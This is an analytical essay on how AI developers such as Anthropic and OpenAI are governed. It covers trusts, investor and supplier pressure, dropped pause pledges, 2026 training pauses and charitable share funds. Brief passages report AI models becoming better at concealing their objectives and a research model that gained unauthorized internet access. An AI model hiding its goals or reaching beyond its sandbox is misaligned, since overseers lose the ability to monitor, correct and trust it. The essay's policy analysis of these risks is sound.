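The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power over Novo Nordisk in 2025, after the company's shares had fallen sharply. It demanded a bigger change to the board than the company's directors would accept, and the chair and six other independent directors stepped down. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been the company's chief executive for 16 years, took over as the company's chair. He knew the business at least as well as the departing directors. The foundation had ample money, and no rival employer was offering to hire all of the company's employees.

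OpenAI's directors had none of these advantages. They lacked information about their own company and shared very little of what they had with the staff, who heard Altman's side directly from him. If the board had shown senior researchers its evidence before acting, it might have kept enough of them to keep the company running. It could not have forced them to stay, since California law bars most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

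The Ben & Jerry's board faced a similar problem, because everyone who worked at the company, including the people who ran the website, reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen. The announcement of the board's decision therefore included a sentence the board opposed.

OpenAI could not train or run its models for long without Microsoft's computers, and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation lost its main funder, Unilever, when the two fell out. A guardian planning to refuse something investors badly want needs enough cash and computing power to keep the company running for months without their support.

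Not having a new chief executive ready may have hurt OpenAI's board most. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the first joined the revolt against it. Sutskever said in his deposition that, the day after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Practical obstacles ended the idea. The board should have looked for a successor before dismissing Altman, though it would have been hard to keep the search secret from him.

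Anthropic's Trust would face the same difficulty if the directors it elects ever wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei. They would need a successor who could run one of the world's most valuable companies, understood its models and could persuade its researchers to stay. Seven co-founders with a majority of the general shareholder vote might meanwhile be urging those researchers to leave. In 2026 the trustees left a seat on the company's board empty for at least four months.

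## Does investor pressure prevail even without votes?

Investors who cannot elect directors can still influence an AI developer. The company needs their money to pay for computers, its employees' wealth depends on the share price, and rivals can take its customers if it waits. Anthropic did not always yield to this pressure in 2026. It refused terms that the US military wanted and lost government business as a result, and eleven days after its shares began trading it announced that it had delayed training its next model. But it had also dropped its firmest safety promise, a pledge to pause, in the same month that it raised $30 billion.

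It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic's Trust, the OpenAI Foundation or PBC law affected these decisions. In most cases, the public record shows only what the company or its chief executive announced.

### Paying for the computers

Developers usually commit to computing capacity years before they know what their models will earn. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as showing roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, a different and apparently narrower measure.

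Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed. Investors then paid roughly $94 billion for shares in the listing, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports a separate private placement of $26 billion. Even if the company received all of that money, it would cover less than a third of the $800 billion. Customers, lenders or new investors will have to supply the rest.

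As an illustration, if the commitments fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, and computing is not its only expense. Anthropic would therefore have to keep growing just to pay its suppliers. That is plausible, since its revenue rose 45% in three months, but much of the growth depends on releasing better models.

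Sharma (2026) proposes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. In Sharma's illustration, Anthropic would owe its suppliers about $20 billion over those 90 days. It could afford that, and not all the money would be wasted, because the computers could still serve customers with older models or run safety tests.

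A company with this much cash can therefore survive a short pause. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, made a similar point on the first day of trading, saying that the listing had strengthened the company financially and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". His claim is plausible for a delay of a few months. A two-year delay would cost $160 billion on the same assumptions, and by then Anthropic might have lost the technical lead that makes investors willing to fund it. Investors would not have to make threats, because executives already know how much money they will need to raise from them.

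### Suppliers who own shares, and lenders

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing capacity and together own about 28% of the company in nonvoting stock. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an account of Anthropic's finances written before the public filing, lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business.

A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer can profit from a new model both through its stake and by selling the computing that runs the model. In the hypothetical $20 billion release from earlier sections, Amazon's 14.6% stake would entitle it to about $2.7 billion of the shareholders' expected gain, not counting profit from any extra computing it sold. Amazon cannot vote for the release, but it can decide how much new capacity to offer Anthropic later and at what price.

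Existing contracts limit this power. A supplier that has promised capacity cannot withdraw it just because it dislikes a cautious decision. If Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the computers, a short pause costs the supplier little. Suppliers have more influence when Anthropic needs to renew or expand a contract. Google's interests are mixed, because a delay at Anthropic would lower the value of its stake but help its own Gemini models.

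Debt constrains a company more than stock does, because a borrower has to pay on fixed dates. Rijo's review of the filing's exhibits found 9% interest on $42 billion of notes for Broadcom chips. That is about $3.8 billion a year, due whether or not a new model is ready.

MPower, the student lender in *Drakes Landing*, shows how much influence a company's own lenders can have. The safe harbor protected MPower's directors in court, but they still needed cash and ended up offering control of the company to two funds that already held its debt.

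### Employees and the share price

Anthropic's 5,300 employees own an estimated $232 billion of its stock, according to NPR. That averages about $44 million each. If the estimate includes the seven co-founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million.

Shareholders expect to gain $18.5 billion, or about 1.2% of the company's value, from the hypothetical release. Refusing the release would cost the average employee between $210,000 and $540,000 in expected wealth. Long-serving employees would lose far more and recent recruits much less. Not all of them will decide based on the money alone, since many joined because they worry about AI.

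Employees can also reduce their exposure by selling stock. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. People who have already sold enough stock to live on may find it easier to support a costly delay.

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, told NPR that the share price will react if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, giving investors a reason to press the company. Investors in an ordinary company could eventually replace the directors, but at Anthropic the pressure would come mainly from the lower price itself, which would make stock less attractive as pay and force the company to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Issuing shares does not dilute the votes of the founders or the Trust, so Anthropic can tolerate a low price better than most companies can, though it cannot stop its researchers from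 leaving for a competitor whose stock is rising.

### Competitors who keep going

The same competitors can use a delay to win customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead might not last, and noted that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said the situation calls for more caution.

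Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers' choice about whether to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better commercially by carrying on, whatever the others do. Executives can therefore believe that the industry is moving too fast and still approve the next training run.

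Anthropic has said that a pause would require the leading developers to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who doubts that this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's position is convenient for a company that wants to continue development, but it could still be correct.

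Whether one company's caution helps depends partly on the danger. Withholding a model because criminals could use it to write malware achieves little once a rival sells one that is equally good at it. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, each new model adds its own risk. If two releases each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 2 in 1,000, and one company can halve it by waiting. On the figures in the hypothetical release, waiting still saves society an expected $100 billion.

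### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift." Their 2017 argument does not depend on anyone being especially greedy.

Suppose a company uses a clean but expensive process, and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to switch to a dirty process offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling, and knows that 100 shares are too few to decide whether the bid succeeds. Most shareholders might therefore sell, even if they would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who expect this may adopt the dirty process first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

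Anthropic is mostly protected from hostile takeovers, because nobody can take it over against the wishes of both its founders and its board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such defenses guard against the wrong people. It calls suppliers and employees "superstakeholders" when they also have a large stake in a developer's future profits. At OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft and the staff defeated a board that investors could not vote out.

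Tallarita was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Board Agenda (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", and that the profit motive would be hard to contain even with an inventive structure. Anthropic's listing met only half of that standard, because it left outside investors with very little power but gave the founders, several of whom run the company, a majority of the general shareholder vote.

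The 2026 filing worried him for the same reason. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to spend a few more months testing a model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". NPR adds that all seven co-founders, acting with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the Trust. If the votes of their special share count toward that majority, the founders could dissolve it without anyone else's support.

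The theory is hard to test because almost any behavior can seem to fit it. A critic can cite a quick release as evidence of drift and dismiss a delay as public relations. Expensive choices are a better test. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test would come if public benefit "becomes costly". Ortutay points out that Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

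### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors about the technology itself. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models now do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. The company warned that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could undermine that work. It also said that some models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline", and that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

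The company promised much less about what it would do. Sharma says Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release to see whether it could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case, and may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The filing sets no level of danger at which Anthropic must do any of these things.

The filing also leaves unclear who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The company's separate Responsible Scaling Policy normally leaves these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

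Anthropic was more definite about competition. In Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, and that most of the slowdown it favored would have to be industry-wide.

In this wording, Anthropic says only that it might delay, so an investor who loses money because of a delay cannot easily complain. The company also breaks no promise if it goes ahead with a model that alarms its own testers.

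### The promise to pause

Anthropic's rule was firmer in September 2023, when it committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The company was then worth around $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

The policy loosened in stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones. In response, SaferAI, an organization that rates how developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside expert review in some cases, and published safety goals that the company calls nonbinding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion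 that month at a valuation of $380 billion.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses instead that every loosening came at a higher valuation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost anything it did in those years came at a higher one. No public evidence shows that an investor asked for the change. Still, a pledge to stop at any cost would have worried anyone about to put billions into the company, and its executives would have known that without being told.

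The trustees probably had a say in this decision. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, which by February had chosen two or three of the directors. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the trustees knew the company was dropping the pledge and either agreed or failed to prevent it. They may well have found Kaplan's argument convincing.

The current policy also gives the trustees a power they lack under the charter. Sharma reports that if Anthropic wants to proceed largely on the grounds that its systems add little to the risk other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. A veto is sensible here because executives under commercial pressure will be very tempted to argue that their rivals are just as dangerous.

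But the veto is in a company policy, and Anthropic has shown that it can rewrite that policy. Outsiders would also find it difficult to challenge trustees who approved a poor report. Sharma writes that to enforce the trust agreement, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit.

### Refusing the Pentagon and restricting models

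In the same month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused to let the US military, a customer, use its models for any lawful purpose. It would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and has warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

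This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a serious loss for a principle. But the dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, and refusing did not mean Anthropic had to stop competing to build better ones.

Anthropic has also announced a halt to the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it improves its filters against misuse (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The halt costs the company sales, but it may also save scarce computing capacity and avoid lawsuits, so an ordinary board could justify it to shareholders quite easily.

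Anthropic can still use a model it doesn't sell to write code and help design the next model, so withholding it from sale does little to slow the company's own progress. The company has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that following this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

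Amodei argues that responsible practices also help Anthropic recruit, and that competitors copy them once they see candidates choosing Anthropic for that reason. If so, some of what Anthropic appears to sacrifice for its mission is an investment in its business. That makes the company more likely to keep behaving well, but a choice that appears to cost it money doesn't prove that it put its mission ahead of profit.

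### The six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted time to improve both. No incident had prompted the delay.

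Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland considers the delay less significant. In the AI Futures Project's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two claims are compatible because a delay can cost shareholders a fair amount of money and still do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, but its next model could reach customers weeks later than planned, which might be expensive if a competitor releases a better one first.

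A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to other work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic also needs to protect its model weights. Thieves who copied them could destroy much of what investors had just paid for, so better security serves shareholders as well as the public.

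Still, Anthropic announced its latest steps soon after selling shares to the public, and Amodei's essay describes them as voluntary and unilateral. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not pace itself alone. The timing suggests that investors have less control than the simplest version of amoral drift implies.

Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided" on the delay, and credited neither the board nor the Trust. "We" might include them, since the Trust's directors may have asked for higher standards or approved the plan, but it could equally mean a few executives. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

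### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. According to Axios, Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In its November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

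This halt was broader than Anthropic's because it covered evaluation as well as training, but it lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also had strong business reasons to stop. Another attack by its models would have exposed the company to lawsuits and alarmed customers, and in November California sued over the July incident.

Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. The committee had the authority to order the September pause, but there is no clear public evidence that it did.

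At the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". If an executive can start a pause without anyone's approval, they can usually end it without approval too.

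### Did the guardians make a difference?

| Decision | Cost to the company | Stated reason | Who decided, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | none; the change removed a possible future cost | stopping alone would not help while rivals continued | probably the board, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | federal business, and possibly other customers | opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | the company; no known role for the Trust |
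| Anthropic restricts new frontier models, November 2026 | lost or delayed sales | its filters against misuse need improvement | Amodei announced it; no known role for the Trust |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | at least six weeks on its next model | higher standards of alignment and security | Amodei announced it; no known role for the Trust |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, September 2026 | 11 days of work on its strongest models | a research model had gained limited internet access | the company; no known role for the Foundation |
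| OpenAI delays two releases, dates not public | unknown | not public | the Foundation's safety committee asked for both delays |

OpenAI's safety committee delayed two releases, which is the clearest sign of a guardian affecting a decision. According to the committee's chair, the delays met no resistance, so they do not show how the committee would fare in a conflict. None of the public explanations for the other decisions credits PBC duties either, which is not surprising because directors rarely cite the statute when they announce a delay.

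A guardian can also influence decisions without leaving a record, if executives choose the cautious option because they expect difficult questions. Anthropic's founders now delay models because they believe AI is dangerous, and they may have designed the Trust for the same reason. If so, the Trust might add very little caution until the founders' beliefs changed or other people took over.

Google and Meta offer a rough comparison. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a PBC or has anything like the Trust, yet both Google and Meta have held back AI systems. CNBC reported that Google's leaders told staff in late 2022 that they were moving cautiously on chatbots because mistakes could damage the company's reputation. In June 2023 Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse.

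An ordinary company can evidently hold back a product without a special legal form. But Google's caution did not last long after its competitor OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later, in March 2023. These systems were also far less dangerous than the models of 2026, so holding them back was a much easier decision.

The comparison also suggests that a company's finances and founder control may matter more than whether it is a PBC. Google has a very profitable advertising business, so it could pay for a long pause more easily than a PBC that depends on new investment. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, which protects managers from impatient shareholders much as Anthropic's Class F share does.

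The decisions of 2026 count against the idea that investors always get their way. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays of days or weeks, and Anthropic gave up a major customer. But neither company has publicly made a sacrifice nearly as large as losing its place among the leading developers, and the one promise that might have required this is no longer in force. Investor pressure may limit how much a developer will sacrifice without preventing every sacrifice. Six decisions at two companies are too few to establish that, especially when outsiders know almost nothing about what the boards discussed.

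Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires so little disclosure. Anthropic's trustees could use their pages in the company's annual public benefit report to say whether anyone consulted them about the November delay and whether they asked for a longer one.

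## Do the people exposed to the risk share in the gains, and what would protect them better?

Protecting the public from a powerful AI developer involves lowering the chance of a catastrophe, sharing the profits, and paying for the damage if one happens. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee are meant to lower the risk. To share the profits, Anthropic, its co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation have promised to use stock worth more than $300 billion for the public's benefit. That stock would be almost useless for compensating victims, because a company that caused a catastrophe would probably lose most of its value.

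### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, eight days before it filed for its listing, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations" as possible uses, for example to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic also promised not to use the Fund's stock for lobbying or political donations.

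Lichtenberg reports that the Fund holds 846.8 million shares of nonvoting Class N stock, worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83. That is a very large sum for a charity, but Zinner reports that Anthropic's contracts, nearly all for computing, commit it to pay slightly more than that in the twelve months after September 2026.

Anthropic's board may also add another 2% of the company's shares to the Fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the offer price were the baseline, a rise to $124.50 a share would make the Fund's original shares worth $105 billion, and the extra 2% would bring the total to about $148 billion. The public's share of the company would increase if AI became extraordinarily profitable, unless the board declined to add the shares. OpenAI's old profit caps were also supposed to give the public a larger share in that case.

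Anthropic made the Fund a limited liability company (LLC) that it owns outright. It said this would let it switch between forms of giving, but the structure also lets it give nothing. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says that US foundations have to give away 5% of their assets each year but the LLC does not. A 5% rule would require the Fund to pay out about $3.5 billion a year. Dean adds that Anthropic could take all the money back.

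Very little changes hands until the Fund gives something away. Anthropic owns the LLC and the LLC owns Anthropic stock, so the company's other shareholders still own the whole company between them. Their share starts to shrink only when the Fund sells shares or gives them away.

### The founders, the employees and the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report, values the promise at $112 billion at the offer price, considerably more than the Fund.

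Many employees also plan to give. Anthropic says about half of them take part in its donation-matching program. It has matched some early employees' gifts three to one, so a $1 million gift of stock from one of them could produce $4 million for charity. Anthropic says the Fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 8%, so employees' gifts and the company's matching shares presumably make up most of the rest.

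Much of this money may not reach anyone for a long time. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Giving away $112 billion well is difficult even for people who sincerely want to, and founders who wait for the share price to rise can tell themselves that waiting will help more people.

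The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, is further along in that it already owns the stock. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical defenses against AI's dangers. An early round of grants that December gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits.

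Of these plans, funding AI resilience is the most clearly connected to catastrophic risk. If the money pays for better cyberdefense or faster detection of new diseases, it could protect people who never receive a grant. Anthropic's Fund could pay for similar work at universities and independent institutes. Anthropic plans to keep its own safety research inside the company, because that research also has commercial value.

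### Who chooses the recipients?

The founders and employees presumably choose who receives their gifts, and the OpenAI Foundation's board decides on the foundation's grants. EconoTimes reported that, as of October 21, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the Fund or receive its money. As the Fund's only owner, Anthropic has the final say unless it legally gives up that power. The people exposed to the risk have no vote in any of these decisions and no legal right to a payment.

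OpenAI's arrangement gives the people exposed to the risk slightly more protection, because attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting its charitable purpose. An LLC owned by a company is not automatically a charity, so an official who thought Anthropic was wasting the Fund would probably have much weaker legal grounds to act.

A catastrophe could harm people in every country. Dividing the entire Fund equally among the world's population would give each person a single payment of about $8.50. That would not make up for the risk of even one release like the hypothetical $20 billion one in earlier sections, which exposed each person to about $12 of expected harm.

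Dividing the money that way would make little sense, since $8.50 does little for most people. The $70.3 billion could instead give $70,000 each to a million workers who had lost their jobs, or buy a great deal of medicine for poor countries. These are good uses, but the money would go to people because they are poor or unemployed, and everyone else would still bear the risk without compensation.

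People outside the United States have particular reason to worry about being left out. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty, and several of Anthropic's founders have long been interested in global charity. But they face political pressure to spend the money in the United States. Olson describes attacks by the Trump White House and a former official on the charitable priorities of people at Anthropic, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children.

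Governments could also pass laws to share the gains. Axios reported in June 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. A compulsory scheme could include developers that never volunteered, and legislators rather than executives would decide who benefits. But foreigners would still have no vote. The government would also profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate, which might make it reluctant to stop a lucrative release.

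### Why company stock cannot pay for a catastrophe

Suppose Anthropic's model causes the hypothetical catastrophe, which does $100 trillion of harm, and the company decides to use the whole Fund to help the victims. The stock would presumably fall as soon as investors learned of it. The table starts from the $83 offer price and also includes a smaller disaster that does $1 trillion of harm.

| Fall in the share price | Value of the Fund | Part of $100 trillion it would cover | Part of $1 trillion it would cover |
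|---|---|---|---|
| none | $70.3 billion | 0.07% | 7% |
| 50% | $35.1 billion | 0.035% | 3.5% |
| 90% | $7.0 billion | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 100% | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The top row is unrealistic, and the bottom one is quite likely if courts hold the company responsible. Victims would have a claim on the company's assets ahead of shareholders. They would therefore need the Fund only if Anthropic could not pay them all, and in that case its stock would be worth roughly nothing, and so would the Fund.

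If a court decided that Anthropic was not legally responsible for harm, perhaps because a criminal had misused the model, the company might survive with a lower share price and could choose to compensate people it did not have to pay. But nobody can rely on such generosity when deciding how much risk to accept.

The founders' pledges have the same weakness because they consist of the same stock. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth would lose less value after an accident at Anthropic, but investors might well abandon both companies if they expected governments to shut down advanced AI. Even if none of the stock lost value, the Fund, the founders' pledges and the Foundation's stake would together cover only about 0.3% of $100 trillion.

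Anthropic could partly solve this problem by selling the Fund's shares and buying safer assets, such as government bonds. According to Anthropic's registration statement, Class N stock generally converts to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, so the Fund could sell to ordinary investors. Selling $70 billion of the stock would be three-quarters as large as the first listing, and would have to be spread over several years to avoid pushing down the price.

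A $70 billion bond reserve would be very useful after an accident that did $20 billion of harm and bankrupted a smaller developer. But it would be tiny compared with the harm from a global catastrophe, which might also damage the governments that issued the bonds. For the worst risks, the Fund can do far more good by spending the money beforehand to make them less likely.

### A charity that profits from releases

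Funding charity with company stock also gives the people responsible for the mission a reason to care about the share price. A charitable fund holding 5% of the stock would receive $925 million of the $18.5 billion that shareholders expected to gain from the hypothetical release. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, a common estimate for the best global health charities, that money could save about 185,000 lives.

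A conscientious director might find this more persuasive than any argument about profit, because refusing the release would seem to let 185,000 people die to avoid a danger that has a 99.9% chance of never happening. But that reasoning leaves out the expected harm of $100 billion, which is more than a hundred times the Fund's gain. Directors who distrust the 1 in 1,000 estimate can easily ignore that harm, while the charity's gain is simple to describe.

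The same release at OpenAI would be worth about $4.8 billion to the Foundation, because of its larger stake. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but they may consider the mission. A director could describe $4.8 billion for medical research as a benefit to humanity, even though it depends on the share price just as an investor's profit does. Both companies could prevent this by stating that directors may not count future charitable gifts as a reason to accept a safety risk.

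The possible 2% additions strengthen the incentive at Anthropic. In the example above, a 50% rise in the share price more than doubled the Fund, so the charity would gain proportionally more than ordinary shareholders.

Trustees own no stock, but they may also be tempted by the prospect of gifts to their own organizations. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs a global health charity, which the Fund or Anthropic's employees might support. Banning gifts from the Fund to trustees' own organizations would remove this temptation with very few drawbacks.

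Anthropic may still have good reason to keep the Fund, because $70 billion spent well could do a great deal of good if the company succeeds without causing a disaster. But the Fund barely changes the shareholders' bet, since the other 95% of the stock would still gain about $17.6 billion from the release.

### Weiss's case against relying on company structure

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss uses "aligned structuring" to mean deliberately dividing a company's control and profits so that the public interest comes before profit. The main examples are Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's former capped-profit company. Weiss is skeptical that governments should encourage or require other AI developers to copy them. Such a structure would have to improve safety decisions without driving away the money and talent that developers need.

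Weiss's first doubt about improving decisions is that control doesn't come only from votes. A developer also depends on the people who supply its money, computers and expertise, and mission-minded directors might give in to them if the company would otherwise fail.

Anthropic's listing is a good example of this dependence. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments for it, and in November it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Zinner reports that AMD, a chipmaker, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Such contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic. A full account of who controls the company would still have to include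 these rights.

Weiss also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a lack of competence. Replacing an executive with an outside director who holds no stock could make a board less tempted to approve a dangerous model, but also less able to recognize one.

Weiss thinks capping investors' profits does not solve the problem either. A large technology company may invest in an AI developer mainly to get early access to its models or to sell it computing capacity, and a cap on the profits from its shares does not limit those benefits. Capped investors also gain less from the company's future growth, so they may oppose spending money now on safety measures that pay off later. This is plausible for investors well below their caps, but much less so for those who have nearly reached them.

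Weiss thinks unusual structures will cost too much for most AI startups. Anthropic seems to be an exception. It expects net proceeds of about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale, although the buyers got almost no say over the company. Investors may think the Trust will protect the business from foolish short-term demands. They may also have bought so eagerly because they don't expect the Trust ever to cost them much, which would be worse for the public.

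Weiss recommends that policymakers look at how power works in practice at a company before deciding whether its structure protects anyone. The reforms below are worth much more if they change who has the information, money and time to act than if they only add another sentence to a charter.

### Publish the agreements

The easiest reform would be to require every AI developer with a mission guardian to publish the documents that govern the guardian. These would include trust agreements, voting agreements among shareholders, the contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee its authority, and the LLC agreement for Anthropic's Fund. Delaware could make publication a condition of PBC status for large companies, or a developer could write the requirement into its own charter.

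Outsiders could then find weaknesses before a crisis. They might notice that a group of investors can replace the trustees, or that a company can reclaim money it has promised to charity. Candidates for trustee could also check how much power they would have before lending their reputation to the company.

The best objection to publication is that people who can read an agreement still may have no power to enforce it. Anthropic's Trust agreement has been public since October 2026, and people who dislike its terms still have no way to change them. Publication also matters less for a company with listed shares, because securities law requires it to disclose most of these documents. It would help most at private developers, whose agreements can stay hidden during the years when founders and investors settle who will have control.

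### Let someone other than shareholders sue

Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit against the public's interests. Delaware could give the same right to its attorney general or to a new public official with technical staff. Either could ask a court to suspend a release until the board had properly considered the danger. Unlike a shareholder, neither would have to buy stock before the disputed decision or risk losing money if the suit succeeded.

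An official might abuse this power for political ends, threatening to sue a developer to punish it for its politics or to win a promise to keep jobs in the state. Limiting the power to court orders about serious threats to public safety would reduce this danger, as would requiring a judge's permission to demand confidential documents. Companies could still escape by moving to a state without such an official, unless Congress created the power nationwide.

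Delaware could also let members of the public sue. The US Clean Air Act has long let private citizens sue polluters that break emission limits. A similar rule for AI could let people abroad act through an established nonprofit, so that courts don't face thousands of separate cases. Competitors would be tempted to fund suits that delay a rival's model, so courts would need to make plaintiffs disclose who is funding them.

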